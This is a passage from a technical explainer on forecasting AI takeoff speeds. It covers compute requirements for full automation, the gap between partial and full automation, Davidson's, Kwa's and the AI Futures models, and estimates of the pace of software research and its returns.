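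Very long takeoffs depend more strongly on the compute requirement. Davidson found it hard to make his model produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless full automation required at least 10^38 FLOP. He expected AI to improve quickly once it could do a fifth of cognitive tasks, because investment would be rising and AI would be helping with the research. For full automation to take more than ten years from that point, it would have to be far harder than automating a fifth of tasks, which he already thought was well beyond the AI of 2023.

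Daniel Kokotajlo prefers a much lower figure. In 2021 he wrote a story about the next five years of AI with a median requirement of 3 × 10^29 in mind, and when Davidson's model appeared he used it to check whether the story was consistent. Besides lowering the requirement, he suggested two optional changes. He cut the gap from 4 OOMs to 2, because a smaller requirement probably goes with a smaller gap, and doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better at any requirement. In the model with all three changes, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028.

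The change to the gap is almost necessary, because with a requirement of 3 × 10^29 effective FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks at 3 × 10^25, only ten times the largest training run at the time. Someone who lowers the requirement on the model's web page without changing the gap will see an early date but may miss much of the effect on takeoff. Kokotajlo's settings also show how much the forecast can depend on the base year. If software efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, a 2026 training run the size of Grok 4's already exceeds his requirement.

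A low compute requirement can slow progress after full automation, because fewer copies of the AI can run at first. Davidson calculated that if training required 10^36 FLOP and each copy ran on 10^16 FLOP a second, the world would have enough chips for about ten trillion copies by the time someone trained the system. If the requirement were five orders of magnitude lower and nothing else changed, it would have enough for about 100 million. He warned that below 10^28 FLOP there might be too few copies to speed up research much. A low requirement would then shorten the takeoff to full automation but lengthen the step from there to superintelligence, although he still expected that step to take less than a year.

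### Estimating the requirement from trends

Forecasters can now estimate the compute requirement without starting from the brain. The AI Futures Model extrapolates a currently measurable quantity to the Automated Coder milestone, then converts the result into effective compute. This milestone is narrower than Davidson's because it covers coding at an AI company, not all cognitive work.

The December 2025 version used only the time horizon. Its builders have since described this method as serviceable but badly flawed. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about the shape of the trend. *My picture of the present in AI* says METR's older benchmark has "mostly saturated", so usable measurements are also running out.

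In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift, which is now its preferred method. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI already makes coding twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. His rough lower bound for present uplift, based on a METR study, is 1.04, and starting there would take almost nine doublings, or 44 months. The doubling time is also uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply about two months, or three and a half after correcting for an unusually strong new model, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

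The full model calculates the level of effective compute at which AI can do all the coding. Its inputs are the present uplift, the growth rate of that uplift and an assumption about how the difficulty of coding tasks is distributed.

The revenue method links the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model calculates the matching score and effective compute. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because he supplied the estimates for all three.

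Forecasts based on the brain's compute divide the requirement by the growth rate to get an arrival date, whereas forecasts based on a trend extrapolate the date first and derive the requirement from it. For example, if uplift will reach 20 in 21 months at the present pace and effective compute is growing by 1 OOM a year, the Automated Coder needs 1.75 OOMs more effective compute than today's AI. If effective compute is actually growing by 1.2 OOMs a year, the requirement rises to 2.1 OOMs and the date doesn't change. An error in estimating present growth therefore doesn't affect the arrival date, but a future change in growth still does.

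Davidson's limit on the gap also disappears if takeoff means the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The requirement for the Automated Coder then sets where takeoff starts, and the remaining distance to superintelligence can be larger than that requirement. Only the effect of a late start remains, as in the test runs that delayed the Automated Coder to 2040.

Arrival and takeoff remain linked in the climb from partial to full automation of coding, but in a different way. Automating a fifth of the work gives an uplift of about 1.25. At one doubling every five months, the climb from 1.25 to 20 takes 31 months, of which the last 21 are still to come. If the doubling time is three and a half months, the total falls to 22 months and the remainder to 15. Both times shrink by the same proportion, as they did when growth changed in the small model. A forecaster who reasons this way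 will still expect early arrival to go with fast takeoff, but because progress is quick rather than because the goal is easy.

### If no amount of compute is enough

These estimates all assume that some amount of compute would be enough for full automation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, objected to Cotra's report partly because he expected a new paradigm that no multiplier on existing algorithms could represent. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. The reviewer of Davidson's report had a similar worry about chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer saw this as a new kind of ability, comparable to a person's step from intuition to deliberate thought, that measures of training efficiency would miss.

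The framework partly allows for this. Cotra's method lets a forecaster assign some probability to no amount of compute being enough, and Davidson's definition gives the experts of 2020 several years to learn what works at the larger scale. Any idea discovered later counts as an increase in effective compute, which Davidson states as an assumption.

Events since then have partly supported him. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten article finds that progress has mostly followed predictable trends and no new paradigm of the sort Yudkowsky described has appeared. The time-horizon trend did bend upwards in about 2024, when developers taught models to reason at length before answering, which is close to what the reviewer had in mind. According to the article, the bend is too small to count as a new paradigm, and Davidson's model can represent it as an exchange of thinking time for training compute. Still, representing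 an idea after it has arrived is easier than forecasting it. No experiment could settle whether 10^36 FLOP would have been enough in 2020, because the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would need about five million years to perform that many operations.

If full automation requires an idea that nobody has had yet, its arrival date depends on when someone has that idea, and the compute requirement no longer ties the date to the speed of takeoff. The reviewer thought that a new trick might push AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years, which would make takeoff both early and fast. A trick discovered in 2045 could run on far more chips and might work just as suddenly. Davidson gave a large jump in capability only about a 6% chance, but this possibility was the main reason he put the probability of a takeoff of under a year about ten percentage points higher than in his simulation.

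## The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson's best guess for the automation gap, *G* in the small model, was 4 OOMs, and he thought anything from 1 to 8 OOMs was plausible. At half an OOM a year, that range gives takeoffs of 2 to 16 years. A wider gap makes takeoff longer in nearly every model, but it can make the arrival date earlier or later, depending on which end of the gap the forecaster holds fixed.

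### Where the estimate of 4 OOMs comes from

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* combines several kinds of indirect evidence. The last column below shows how much weight he gave each, from 1 to 5. He also gave weight to the upper limit that the full-automation requirement sets on the gap, and to how far AI at the time was from doing a fifth of all tasks.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
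|---|---|---|
| Gains within one field as training runs grow | about 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Differences between fields in the compute AI needs | about 5 OOMs, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Training on long tasks | more than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | about 3 OOMs, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 OOMs, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller than otherwise | 4 |

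Davidson estimated the gap partly from AI progress within single fields. GPT-3 used about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-2, and he guessed that once AI could do a fifth of language tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do all of them. He reduced the resulting 5 OOMs to 4 because newer training methods get more out of each OOM. The board game Go gives a lower figure. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to AlphaGo's Elo rating, and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, so covering that distance takes 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. Paid work is much more varied than Go, so he treated 4 OOMs as a soft minimum.

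AI also does better at work where training data is plentiful or answers are easy to check, so it may manage a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest. When Lukas Finnveden extrapolated language models' benchmark scores, the easiest benchmark passed 90% with about 4 to 5 OOMs less compute than the hardest. Davidson lowered this gap to 3 OOMs, then added 2 because jobs differ from one another more than benchmarks do. The compute needed also depends on the training method. AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft partly by playing it, took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-1, a language model of similar size. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* also gives a historical precedent. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, by methods that come nowhere near automating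 the rest.

The argument about long tasks uses Cotra's horizon length, which is the amount of thinking AI does per training data point. A horizon of one month is about 5 OOMs longer than a horizon of ten seconds. If short-horizon training is enough for a fifth of the work, but the rest requires AI to learn from month-long projects, the gap between partial and full automation is at least that large. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he found the concept of horizon length debatable, though he gave it more weight in scenarios where full automation is very hard.

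Comparing human brains gives a smaller estimate of the gap. Davidson interprets the research as suggesting that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain about ten times as large and add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, because it also needs ten times the data, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. This estimate treats intelligence as a single scale, but a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. Davidson raised his estimate to allow for such cases.

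Davidson's last argument is that firms may find it hard to hand over part of a job. In a simple example, all work consists of 100 small tasks, every job uses 90 of them, and a firm cannot use AI in a job until AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, firms can automate hardly any part of any job until it can do nearly 90 of the 100. It then needs only about ten more to do every job completely. The argument is weaker if takeoff is slow, because firms would have years to reorganise work around what AI can do, whereas Davidson's definition of "readily" allows them only one year.

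His combined estimate was 4 OOMs, or 2 to 3 if full automation requires only 10^30 FLOP and 5 to 6 if it requires 10^38 or more. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* argues that this is probably too low. The reviewer called it a category error to use evidence from single fields, because the gap is about how much harder the hardest kind of work is than the easiest, and AI had passed the best humans in some fields before it started on others. The reviewer also objected that the brain comparisons give only minimum values. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another that it is at least 5, the conclusion is 5 or more, not an average of 3.5. That is hard to dispute, and it leaves the difficulty of partial automation as the main reason to expect a small gap.

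### What newer systems have shown

The brain comparisons are as speculative as they were in 2023, but developers have since scaled AI much further. The AI Futures Model estimates that GPT-5 is about 4 OOMs of effective compute above GPT-4. That is as large as Davidson's entire gap, yet GPT-5 could not do every cognitive task. The gap can therefore be 4 OOMs only if GPT-4 had not reached the 20% milestone, which it probably had not.

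Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested both uneven strengths and long tasks. They gave 41 language models more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs and asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept the answers without edits. When a task took a human ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points. The decline is four times as steep on METR's software and research tasks, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, while larger models of the same age improved mainly on short ones. So long tasks do not look like a separate obstacle 5 orders of magnitude further on, at least for this kind of work. Whitfill and colleagues also observe that METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at constant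 rates from 2019 to 2025.

The models' success rates were also fairly even across types of work, ranging from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair work. However, Mertens and colleagues had used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would reduce the time needed by at least 10%. Every prompt contained all the information needed, and the models could write at most 700 words. The study thus left out much of the work that is likely to be hardest for AI, such as projects that involve many files or repeated dealings with other people.

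Even so, the study's results point to a wide gap. On tasks that take a human an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, or by about 0.35 a year in log-odds. At that pace, a success rate would take almost eight years to climb from 20% to 80%. Effective compute would grow by about 9 OOMs in that time at the recent rate of 1.2 OOMs a year. This is only a rough comparison, because a success rate is not the share of tasks that AI can take over. The newest models in the study are also more than a year old.

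Automation has moved much faster inside AI companies. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the share above 90% when it counts all work on which AI at least "collaborates". The company evidently did not need decades of reorganisation to hand over part of its work. No one will know whether partial automation comes only shortly before full automation, as Davidson's example implies, until some company automates the rest.

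For the wider economy, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that each gain in accuracy costs more than the one before, so for many tasks the cheapest long-run arrangement is to automate part of the work and leave the rest to people. This argument is about cost rather than feasibility, but Davidson's "readily" requires automation to be profitable, so high costs for the last gains in accuracy would widen his gap too.

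### Fixing one end of the gap

A forecaster who decides that the gap is wider than they thought must also think that full automation is harder or the 20% milestone is easier than they thought. Suppose again that, in the small model, help from AI raises growth from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year at partial automation. The table shows three ways to widen the gap from 4 OOMs to 6.

| Case | Partial automation | Full automation | Takeoff |
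|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (*R* = 8, *G* = 4) | 8 years away | 12 years away | 4 years |
| 20% point stays, full automation is harder (*R* = 10, *G* = 6) | 8 years away | 14 years away | 6 years |
| Full automation stays, 20% point is easier (*R* = 8, *G* = 6) | 4 years away | 10 years away | 6 years |
| Each end moves by 1 OOM (*R* = 9, *G* = 6) | 6 years away | 12 years away | 6 years |

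Takeoff lasts 6 years in all three cases, but the date of full automation differs. When the 20% point is fixed, the extra orders of magnitude raise the requirement for full automation, which arrives two years later. When that requirement is fixed instead, AI starts helping sooner and full automation arrives two years earlier. In the third case, the date doesn't change.

The size of this second effect depends on how much AI speeds up growth. If AI multiplies growth by *k* after partial automation, an OOM that would have taken 1/*g* years takes 1/(*kg*) years instead. Each year that a wider gap adds to takeoff then brings full automation forward by *k* − 1 years. In Davidson's simulations, automation made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, which would give 1.5 years. When he adjusted his full model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three, the same ratio. This is also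 why he thought that delaying full automation past 2060 would probably take both a high requirement and a narrow gap.

A critic of Davidson's model accepted that it behaves this way but doubted that the world does. Evidence for a wider gap may also be evidence about other inputs. For example, if firms struggle to fit AI into their work, the tasks left to humans may hold back research more than expected, and AI systems that need a lot of computing time for each task may not be worth running. The critic widened the gap to 7 OOMs, strengthened the bottlenecks in research and no longer let thinking time replace training compute. With the requirement for full automation unchanged, Davidson's model then gave a slower takeoff and a later arrival. In the small model, this corresponds to a higher *G* and a lower *k*.

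Which end of the gap to hold fixed depends on where the forecaster's knowledge comes from. Someone who starts from the brain estimates the requirement for full automation and must guess how much earlier partial automation comes, so a narrow gap means a late and sudden takeoff. Someone who starts from what AI can do today knows more about the lower end, and a wide gap mostly means a longer wait for full automation. Once AI passes the 20% milestone, every forecaster will be able to start from the lower end, and uncertainty about the gap will strengthen the correlation between late arrival and slow takeoff instead of weakening it.

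### Why a harder goal can bring investment forward

In Davidson's model, investors "wake up" and start spending much more on AI at the 6% automation milestone. The critic raised the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widened the gap between 20% and full automation from 4 orders of magnitude to 7, which kept the 20% milestone at 10^32 FLOP. This change should have made only the hardest tasks harder, but it also made the wake-up come about two and a half years earlier.

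Widening the gap stretches the entire range of task difficulty, including the part below 20%, because the code places every milestone at a fixed multiple of the gap below full automation. The 50% milestone is four-sevenths of a gap below, the 20% milestone is one gap below, and the easiest tasks are one and a half gaps below. The model interpolates linearly between the specified milestones on a logarithmic scale.

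| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective FLOP if the full requirement is 10^36 and the gap 4 OOMs | Effective FLOP if the full requirement is 10^39 and the gap 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks | 10^30.0 | 10^28.5 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 |
| 20% | 10^32.0 | 10^32.0 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35.0 |
| 100% | 10^36.0 | 10^39.0 |

Investors can wake up earlier even when 20% automation becomes harder to reach. With Kokotajlo's settings, this happens when the requirement for full automation rises from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 FLOP and the gap widens from 2 OOMs to 5.

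The critic rewrote the code so that milestones below 20% depend only on the 20% point. In the example with a gap of 7 OOMs, this does not move the wake-up but lengthens takeoff from 8.6 years to 11. The new code also raises the 50% milestone from 10^35 to about 5 × 10^36 FLOP, so AI helps less during the takeoff itself, which may explain part of the increase.

The opposite case shows the assumption's effect on the coupling more clearly. Suppose a new trick turns AI that can do a fifth of tasks into AI that can do all of them, so that the gap nearly vanishes while the 20% point stays at 10^32. In the original model, the easy tasks then cluster near 10^32 too, so investors wake up three years later than before and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. In the rewritten model, the wake-up date doesn't change and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts under a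 year in both. The original code therefore understates the trick's effect on the arrival date by more than half, and makes the link between early arrival and fast takeoff look weaker than it would be.

Stretching the whole range reflects a belief about the world rather than a programming mistake. Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% point, they are probably close together below it too. That is reasonable for someone who is unsure how much tasks differ in general, but it is a poor way to represent new information about the hardest tasks alone, and the model's web page has no warning for users who move the sliders for that purpose. Davidson also expected the climb from 1% to 20% to take at least about as many OOMs as the climb from 20% to 100%, but his best-guess settings give 1.9 OOMs for the first and 4 for the second. When the critic changed the code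 to match this view, full automation came a little over two years sooner.

*GATE* borrows Davidson's gap but avoids the side effect. Its gap begins where AI first adds to the share of tasks already automated at the start of the simulation, and from there the share rises to 100% linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Changing the gap's width can't shift the tasks below it, because there are none. If a user makes full automation harder and keeps the lower end fixed, every later milestone takes more compute.

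### Starting from today's automated share

Kwa's model for METR has no 20% point and no requirement for full automation. It starts from an estimate of how much AI research and development AI could already automate in January 2026, which Kwa puts between 25% and 50%. The automated share *f* then follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve as effective compute grows:

ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *v* · ln(*E* / *E*₅₀)

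The left side is the log-odds of the automated share. *E* is the effective compute of the best AI, *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the work, and *v* is the automation velocity. Each time *E* grows by a factor of e^(1/*v*), the log-odds rise by one, so the share rises from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, then to 95%. Kwa chose this shape partly because he expects each step in capability to automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. 1/*v* plays the same role as Davidson's gap, because when it is high, AI must improve a great deal to automate a little more of the work.

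Kwa's range for 1/*v* is 1.5 to 4.2. At 50% automation the log-odds are 0. At 99% there are 99 automated tasks for each one that is not, so the log-odds are ln 99, or about 4.6. Going from 50% to 99% therefore takes 4.6 × 1.5 = 6.9 natural-log units of effective compute at the low end of Kwa's range. An order of magnitude (OOM) is 2.3 such units, so this is 3 OOMs. At the high end, it takes 8.4 OOMs.

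| Climb in the automated share | OOMs if 1/*v* = 1.5 | OOMs if 1/*v* = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% to 99% | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 25% to 99% | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| 20% to 99% | 3.9 | 10.9 |

The last row most closely matches Davidson's gap, although it covers AI research instead of the whole economy. His best guess of 4 OOMs is at the bottom of Kwa's range.

If the share of work AI can do today is held fixed, a wider gap can only delay full automation. Suppose AI could do exactly half of the work in January 2026 and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the product of Kwa's starting rates of fivefold for software and 2.6-fold for chips. Without any acceleration, AI would reach 99% automation in 2.7 years if 1/*v* is 1.5 and in 7.5 years if it is 4.2. If past growth was the same, AI passed 20% about 0.8 years before January 2026 in the first case and 2.3 years before in the second.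 The takeoff from 20% to 99% therefore lasts 3.5 years in the first case and nearly 10 in the second. In Davidson's model, an earlier 20% milestone brings full automation forward because AI gives extra help with research. Here, today's software already reflects that help, so the earlier milestone doesn't offset the delay.

Future help enters through Kwa's second equation, which gives the growth rate of software efficiency *S*:

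*S*′/*S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(−β)

*L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. As in Amdahl's law, dividing *L* by 1 − *f* gives the labour available for each remaining task. That labour rises 50-fold as automation goes from 50% to 99%. If α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, software progress speeds up only 2.2-fold, because research also needs compute. The exponent β, which Kwa puts between 0.3 and 1, sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which counteracts this acceleration.

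Kwa tested how the median year of 99% automation changes with each parameter while the others vary over their whole ranges. High values of β and 1/*v* delay the median most, and the other parameters have modest effects. The median moves from 2032 to 2036 only when 1/*v* exceeds 3.6, the value at which AI needs a 37-fold gain in effective compute to go from 50% to 73% automation. A β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Changing the relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference because both grow quickly in the model.

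Anthropic's figures suggest that 1/*v* could be well below Kwa's range. Going from 1% to 26% raises the log-odds by about 3.5. At Kwa's starting rates, effective compute grows by less than half an OOM in five months, which would make 1/*v* about 0.3, or 0.6 if Anthropic was progressing twice as fast. At 0.6, going from 50% to 99% would take only 1.2 OOMs. The share of Anthropic's code that AI writes rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, which implies a similar 1/*v* of about 0.7 if it started at 3%.

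Neither figure measures exactly what Kwa's *f* measures. Staff may have handed work to AI months after it became able to do it, and AI can write most of a company's code while people still do the slowest parts of the research. Both would make 1/*v* look too small. Kwa suggests estimating 1/*v* from several studies over time of how much AI speeds up work, or by giving older models the tasks people now use newer ones for.

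## The pace of software research and its returns

In the small model, a single number, *g*, covers all growth in effective compute. Much of that growth comes from better software. A forecaster needs to know both the pace of software progress, which is how fast software efficiency is improving now, and its returns, which are how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

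Suppose two forecasters agree that software efficiency triples every year. Alice thinks AI companies achieve this by doubling their research effort annually, while Bob thinks they raise it by only a quarter. Alice's estimate of the returns to research effort is therefore about 1.6, and Bob's is about 4.9. They expect the same progress as long as effort keeps growing as before. But if AI then multiplies research effort by ten, Alice expects the increase to add 1.6 orders of magnitude of software efficiency in the long run, while Bob expects 4.9.

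### How fast software improves now

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability score about sixfold each year. The paper compares models of different sizes that Meta built in the same way, across three generations of LLaMA, to measure how much capability rises with training compute when the software stays the same. It then subtracts that contribution from the scores of the most capable models, which leaves the part due to software. On the paper's scale, capability rises by 0.168 for each natural-log unit of compute, and the software part rises by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction is therefore a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

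The result depends heavily on which LLaMA model is used for comparison. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gives ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

Older estimates are lower, partly because they cover less. The standard figure of threefold a year uses data from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since made large gains in the later stages, where models learn to reason and use tools. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes those stages and finds 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that used the least compute of any so far to reach a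 given capability. A commenter replied that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely account for this result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute, so the next models to match them looked like huge improvements. The result does reflect how little compute others need to catch up, but the date at which AI first reaches a milestone depends more on progress at the frontier.

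Software also accounts for a large part of recent progress. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, better algorithms would have raised frontier scores by about 0.3 points a year at constant training compute, out of a total of 0.55. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years.

A faster pace shortens both forecasts. The table uses the small model with *R* = 8 and *G* = 4, and assumes that the physical compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year.

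| Software improvement per year | Growth of effective compute | Full automation | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.8 OOMs a year | 9.8 years away | 4.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.2 OOMs a year | 6.8 years away | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 OOMs a year | 5.4 years away | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 2.0 OOMs a year | 4.0 years away | 2.0 years |

Davidson used roughly the pace in the first row, and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation two to five years earlier and speed up takeoff.

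The table leaves out AI's help with research. That help makes the pace of software progress matter more for takeoff, because automated research has more to accelerate when software contributes a larger share of total progress. If AI doubled the pace of software progress but had no effect on chips, total growth would rise by only 14% in the first row but by 53% in the third.

### The standard equation

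Most of the models described so far use some version of the same equation for software efficiency, *S*:

*S*′ = *W* · *S*^(1−β)

Software efficiency, *S*, grows at the rate *S*′/*S* = *W* · *S*^(−β), where *S*′ is the rate at which efficiency improves and *W* is research effort, meaning the combined contribution of researchers and the computers they use. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, then after software efficiency doubles, the same effort produces growth only 57% as fast as before, because 2^(−0.8) is about 0.57.

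If we add up progress over time and the starting level is small enough to ignore, *S*^β is proportional to cumulative effort. Doubling that effort multiplies *S* by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings. Davidson's fitted value of 1.25 software doublings per doubling of cumulative spending therefore corresponds to a β of 0.8, and Kokotajlo's 2.5 to a β of 0.4.

With constant effort, each software doubling takes longer than the last. If effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows steadily too, at that rate multiplied by the returns. This is roughly what has happened so far, as companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips every year.

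### When progress sustains itself

Once AI does the research, effort grows with better software as well as with hiring and buying, because better software means more or better AI researchers. Suppose effort grows as *S*^*m*. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *S*^*m* · *S*^(−β), or *S*^(*m*−β). This rate rises as software improves only if *m* is greater than β. If *m* is smaller, progress continues but slows, unless chips or other inputs keep growing.

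An *m* of 1 would mean that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. That could happen if the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers and the extra ones were as useful as the existing ones. If AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, *m* is lower. In the following cases, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year and the number of chips stays constant.

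| *m* | β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 7.9 months | 5.2 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 30 years |

Taken literally, the top two rows imply infinitely many doublings in a finite time, but any real process would reach limits first. In GATE, growth falls towards zero as software efficiency approaches a maximum. Epoch AI sets this maximum by default at 10,000 times the efficiency of early 2025, but considers anything from 100 to a trillion times plausible. Ten doublings are about a 1,000-fold gain, so the default limit would slow these takeoffs well before the tenth.

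Researchers often write the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* is *m* divided by β. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between *m* and β determines how sharply. With *m* = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. With *m* = 0.4 and β = 0.32, *r* is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 95% as long. The lower values could apply if many researchers duplicate one another's work. Epoch AI bases its estimate of this effect on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records of the labour put into it. Labour's contribution to Stockfish grew only as labour to the power of 0.4, so a hundred times the labour would speed up progress about sixfold.

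The AI Futures Model describes acceleration with a different number, *b*, the ratio of each doubling time of research uplift to the one before. Research uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software research as a whole, not just coding. The calculation of *b* leaves out further gains in coding and compute to isolate AI's research taste. If *b* is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which the model's builders call a taste-only singularity.

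In this calculation, uplift grows as *S*^*m*, where *m* is the number of doublings of research taste per doubling of effective compute. One doubling of uplift therefore takes 1/*m* doublings of software, during which the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^((*m*−β)/*m*). The next doubling time changes by the inverse of that factor, so

*b* = 2^(β/*m* − 1)

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median case uses a β of 0.315 and an *m* of 0.248, which makes *b* about 1.2. Each doubling of uplift therefore takes 20% longer than the last, although the simulated values of *b* fall on both sides of 1. Each doubling of software takes only 5% longer than the last, because it takes four of them to double uplift once. The condition for acceleration is the same by either measure, but comparing *b* directly with a ratio of software doubling times gives the wrong idea of how sharply progress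 speeds up or slows down.

### Why returns matter more for takeoff

Returns matter most when research effort departs from its past trend. If AI permanently multiplies effort by some factor, cumulative effort eventually rises by the same factor, and software efficiency ends up higher by that factor raised to the power 1/β.

When AI has automated a fifth of research, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to at most 1.25x. This eventually adds 0.12 OOMs of software efficiency if returns are 1.25, or 0.24 if they are 2.5. At the recent growth rate of 1.2 OOMs a year, the difference is just over a month of progress. When AI has automated 90% of research and multiplies effort by ten, the same returns add 1.25 and 2.5 OOMs, a difference of about a year. After full automation, returns can determine whether progress accelerates at all.

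Higher returns therefore bring arrival forward and speed up takeoff, but they affect takeoff more. They matter less for arrival if the forecaster already knows the pace of research, because much of the period before full automation resembles the past few years. But high returns can still bring arrival forward noticeably in a model where companies automate much of the research several years before they automate all of it. In Kwa's model for METR, a high β, which means lower returns, delays 99% automation because it slows software growth below its starting rate unless automation makes up the difference.

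Pace and returns are also hard to vary independently. Researchers usually estimate returns by dividing the growth of software by the growth of research effort, so a higher estimate of the pace also raises the estimate of returns. Davidson discounted the measured pace, which lowered his estimate of returns to 1.25. Kokotajlo thought the discount was too large, and his estimate of 2.5 is roughly what Davidson's method gives without it.

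### Estimates of the returns

The largest problem is what to count as research effort. Davidson's figures imply that effort was growing by about 25% a year, which he called a shaky estimate. Kwa's inputs imply that it grows about 2.2-fold a year at the midpoints of his ranges. He assumes that AI companies' staff doubles every year and compute grows 2.6-fold, and he gives compute most of the weight. The table shows what each assumption about effort growth implies about the returns, if software and effort have both been growing steadily.

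| Software improvement per year | Returns if effort grows 1.25-fold a year | Returns if effort grows 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| 3-fold | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 6-fold | 8.0 | 2.3 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for recent years, since companies have bought chips far faster than 25% a year. But if compute made up most of the effort behind past progress, AI that replaces researchers multiplies only the smaller part of that effort, so returns of 2.3 do not guarantee acceleration on a constant number of chips.

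Published ranges include values above and below 1. Epoch AI reports that Erdil and colleagues (2024) found returns between 0.5 and 3 across several kinds of software. It also cites Davidson's estimate of 0.8 to 5, and it set GATE's default at 1.25. Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1 for β corresponds to returns between 1 and 3.3.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the returns to software research in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold for acceleration, but the range extends below it. According to the article, the measures of research effort and results are both very imperfect. Outsiders usually have to infer effort from data such as published papers and staff numbers, which are poor evidence of what a company's researchers work on. In *Measurements for understanding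 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to report how it allocates compute and how much of its research AI does. Several years of such figures would make estimating research effort much less of a guess.

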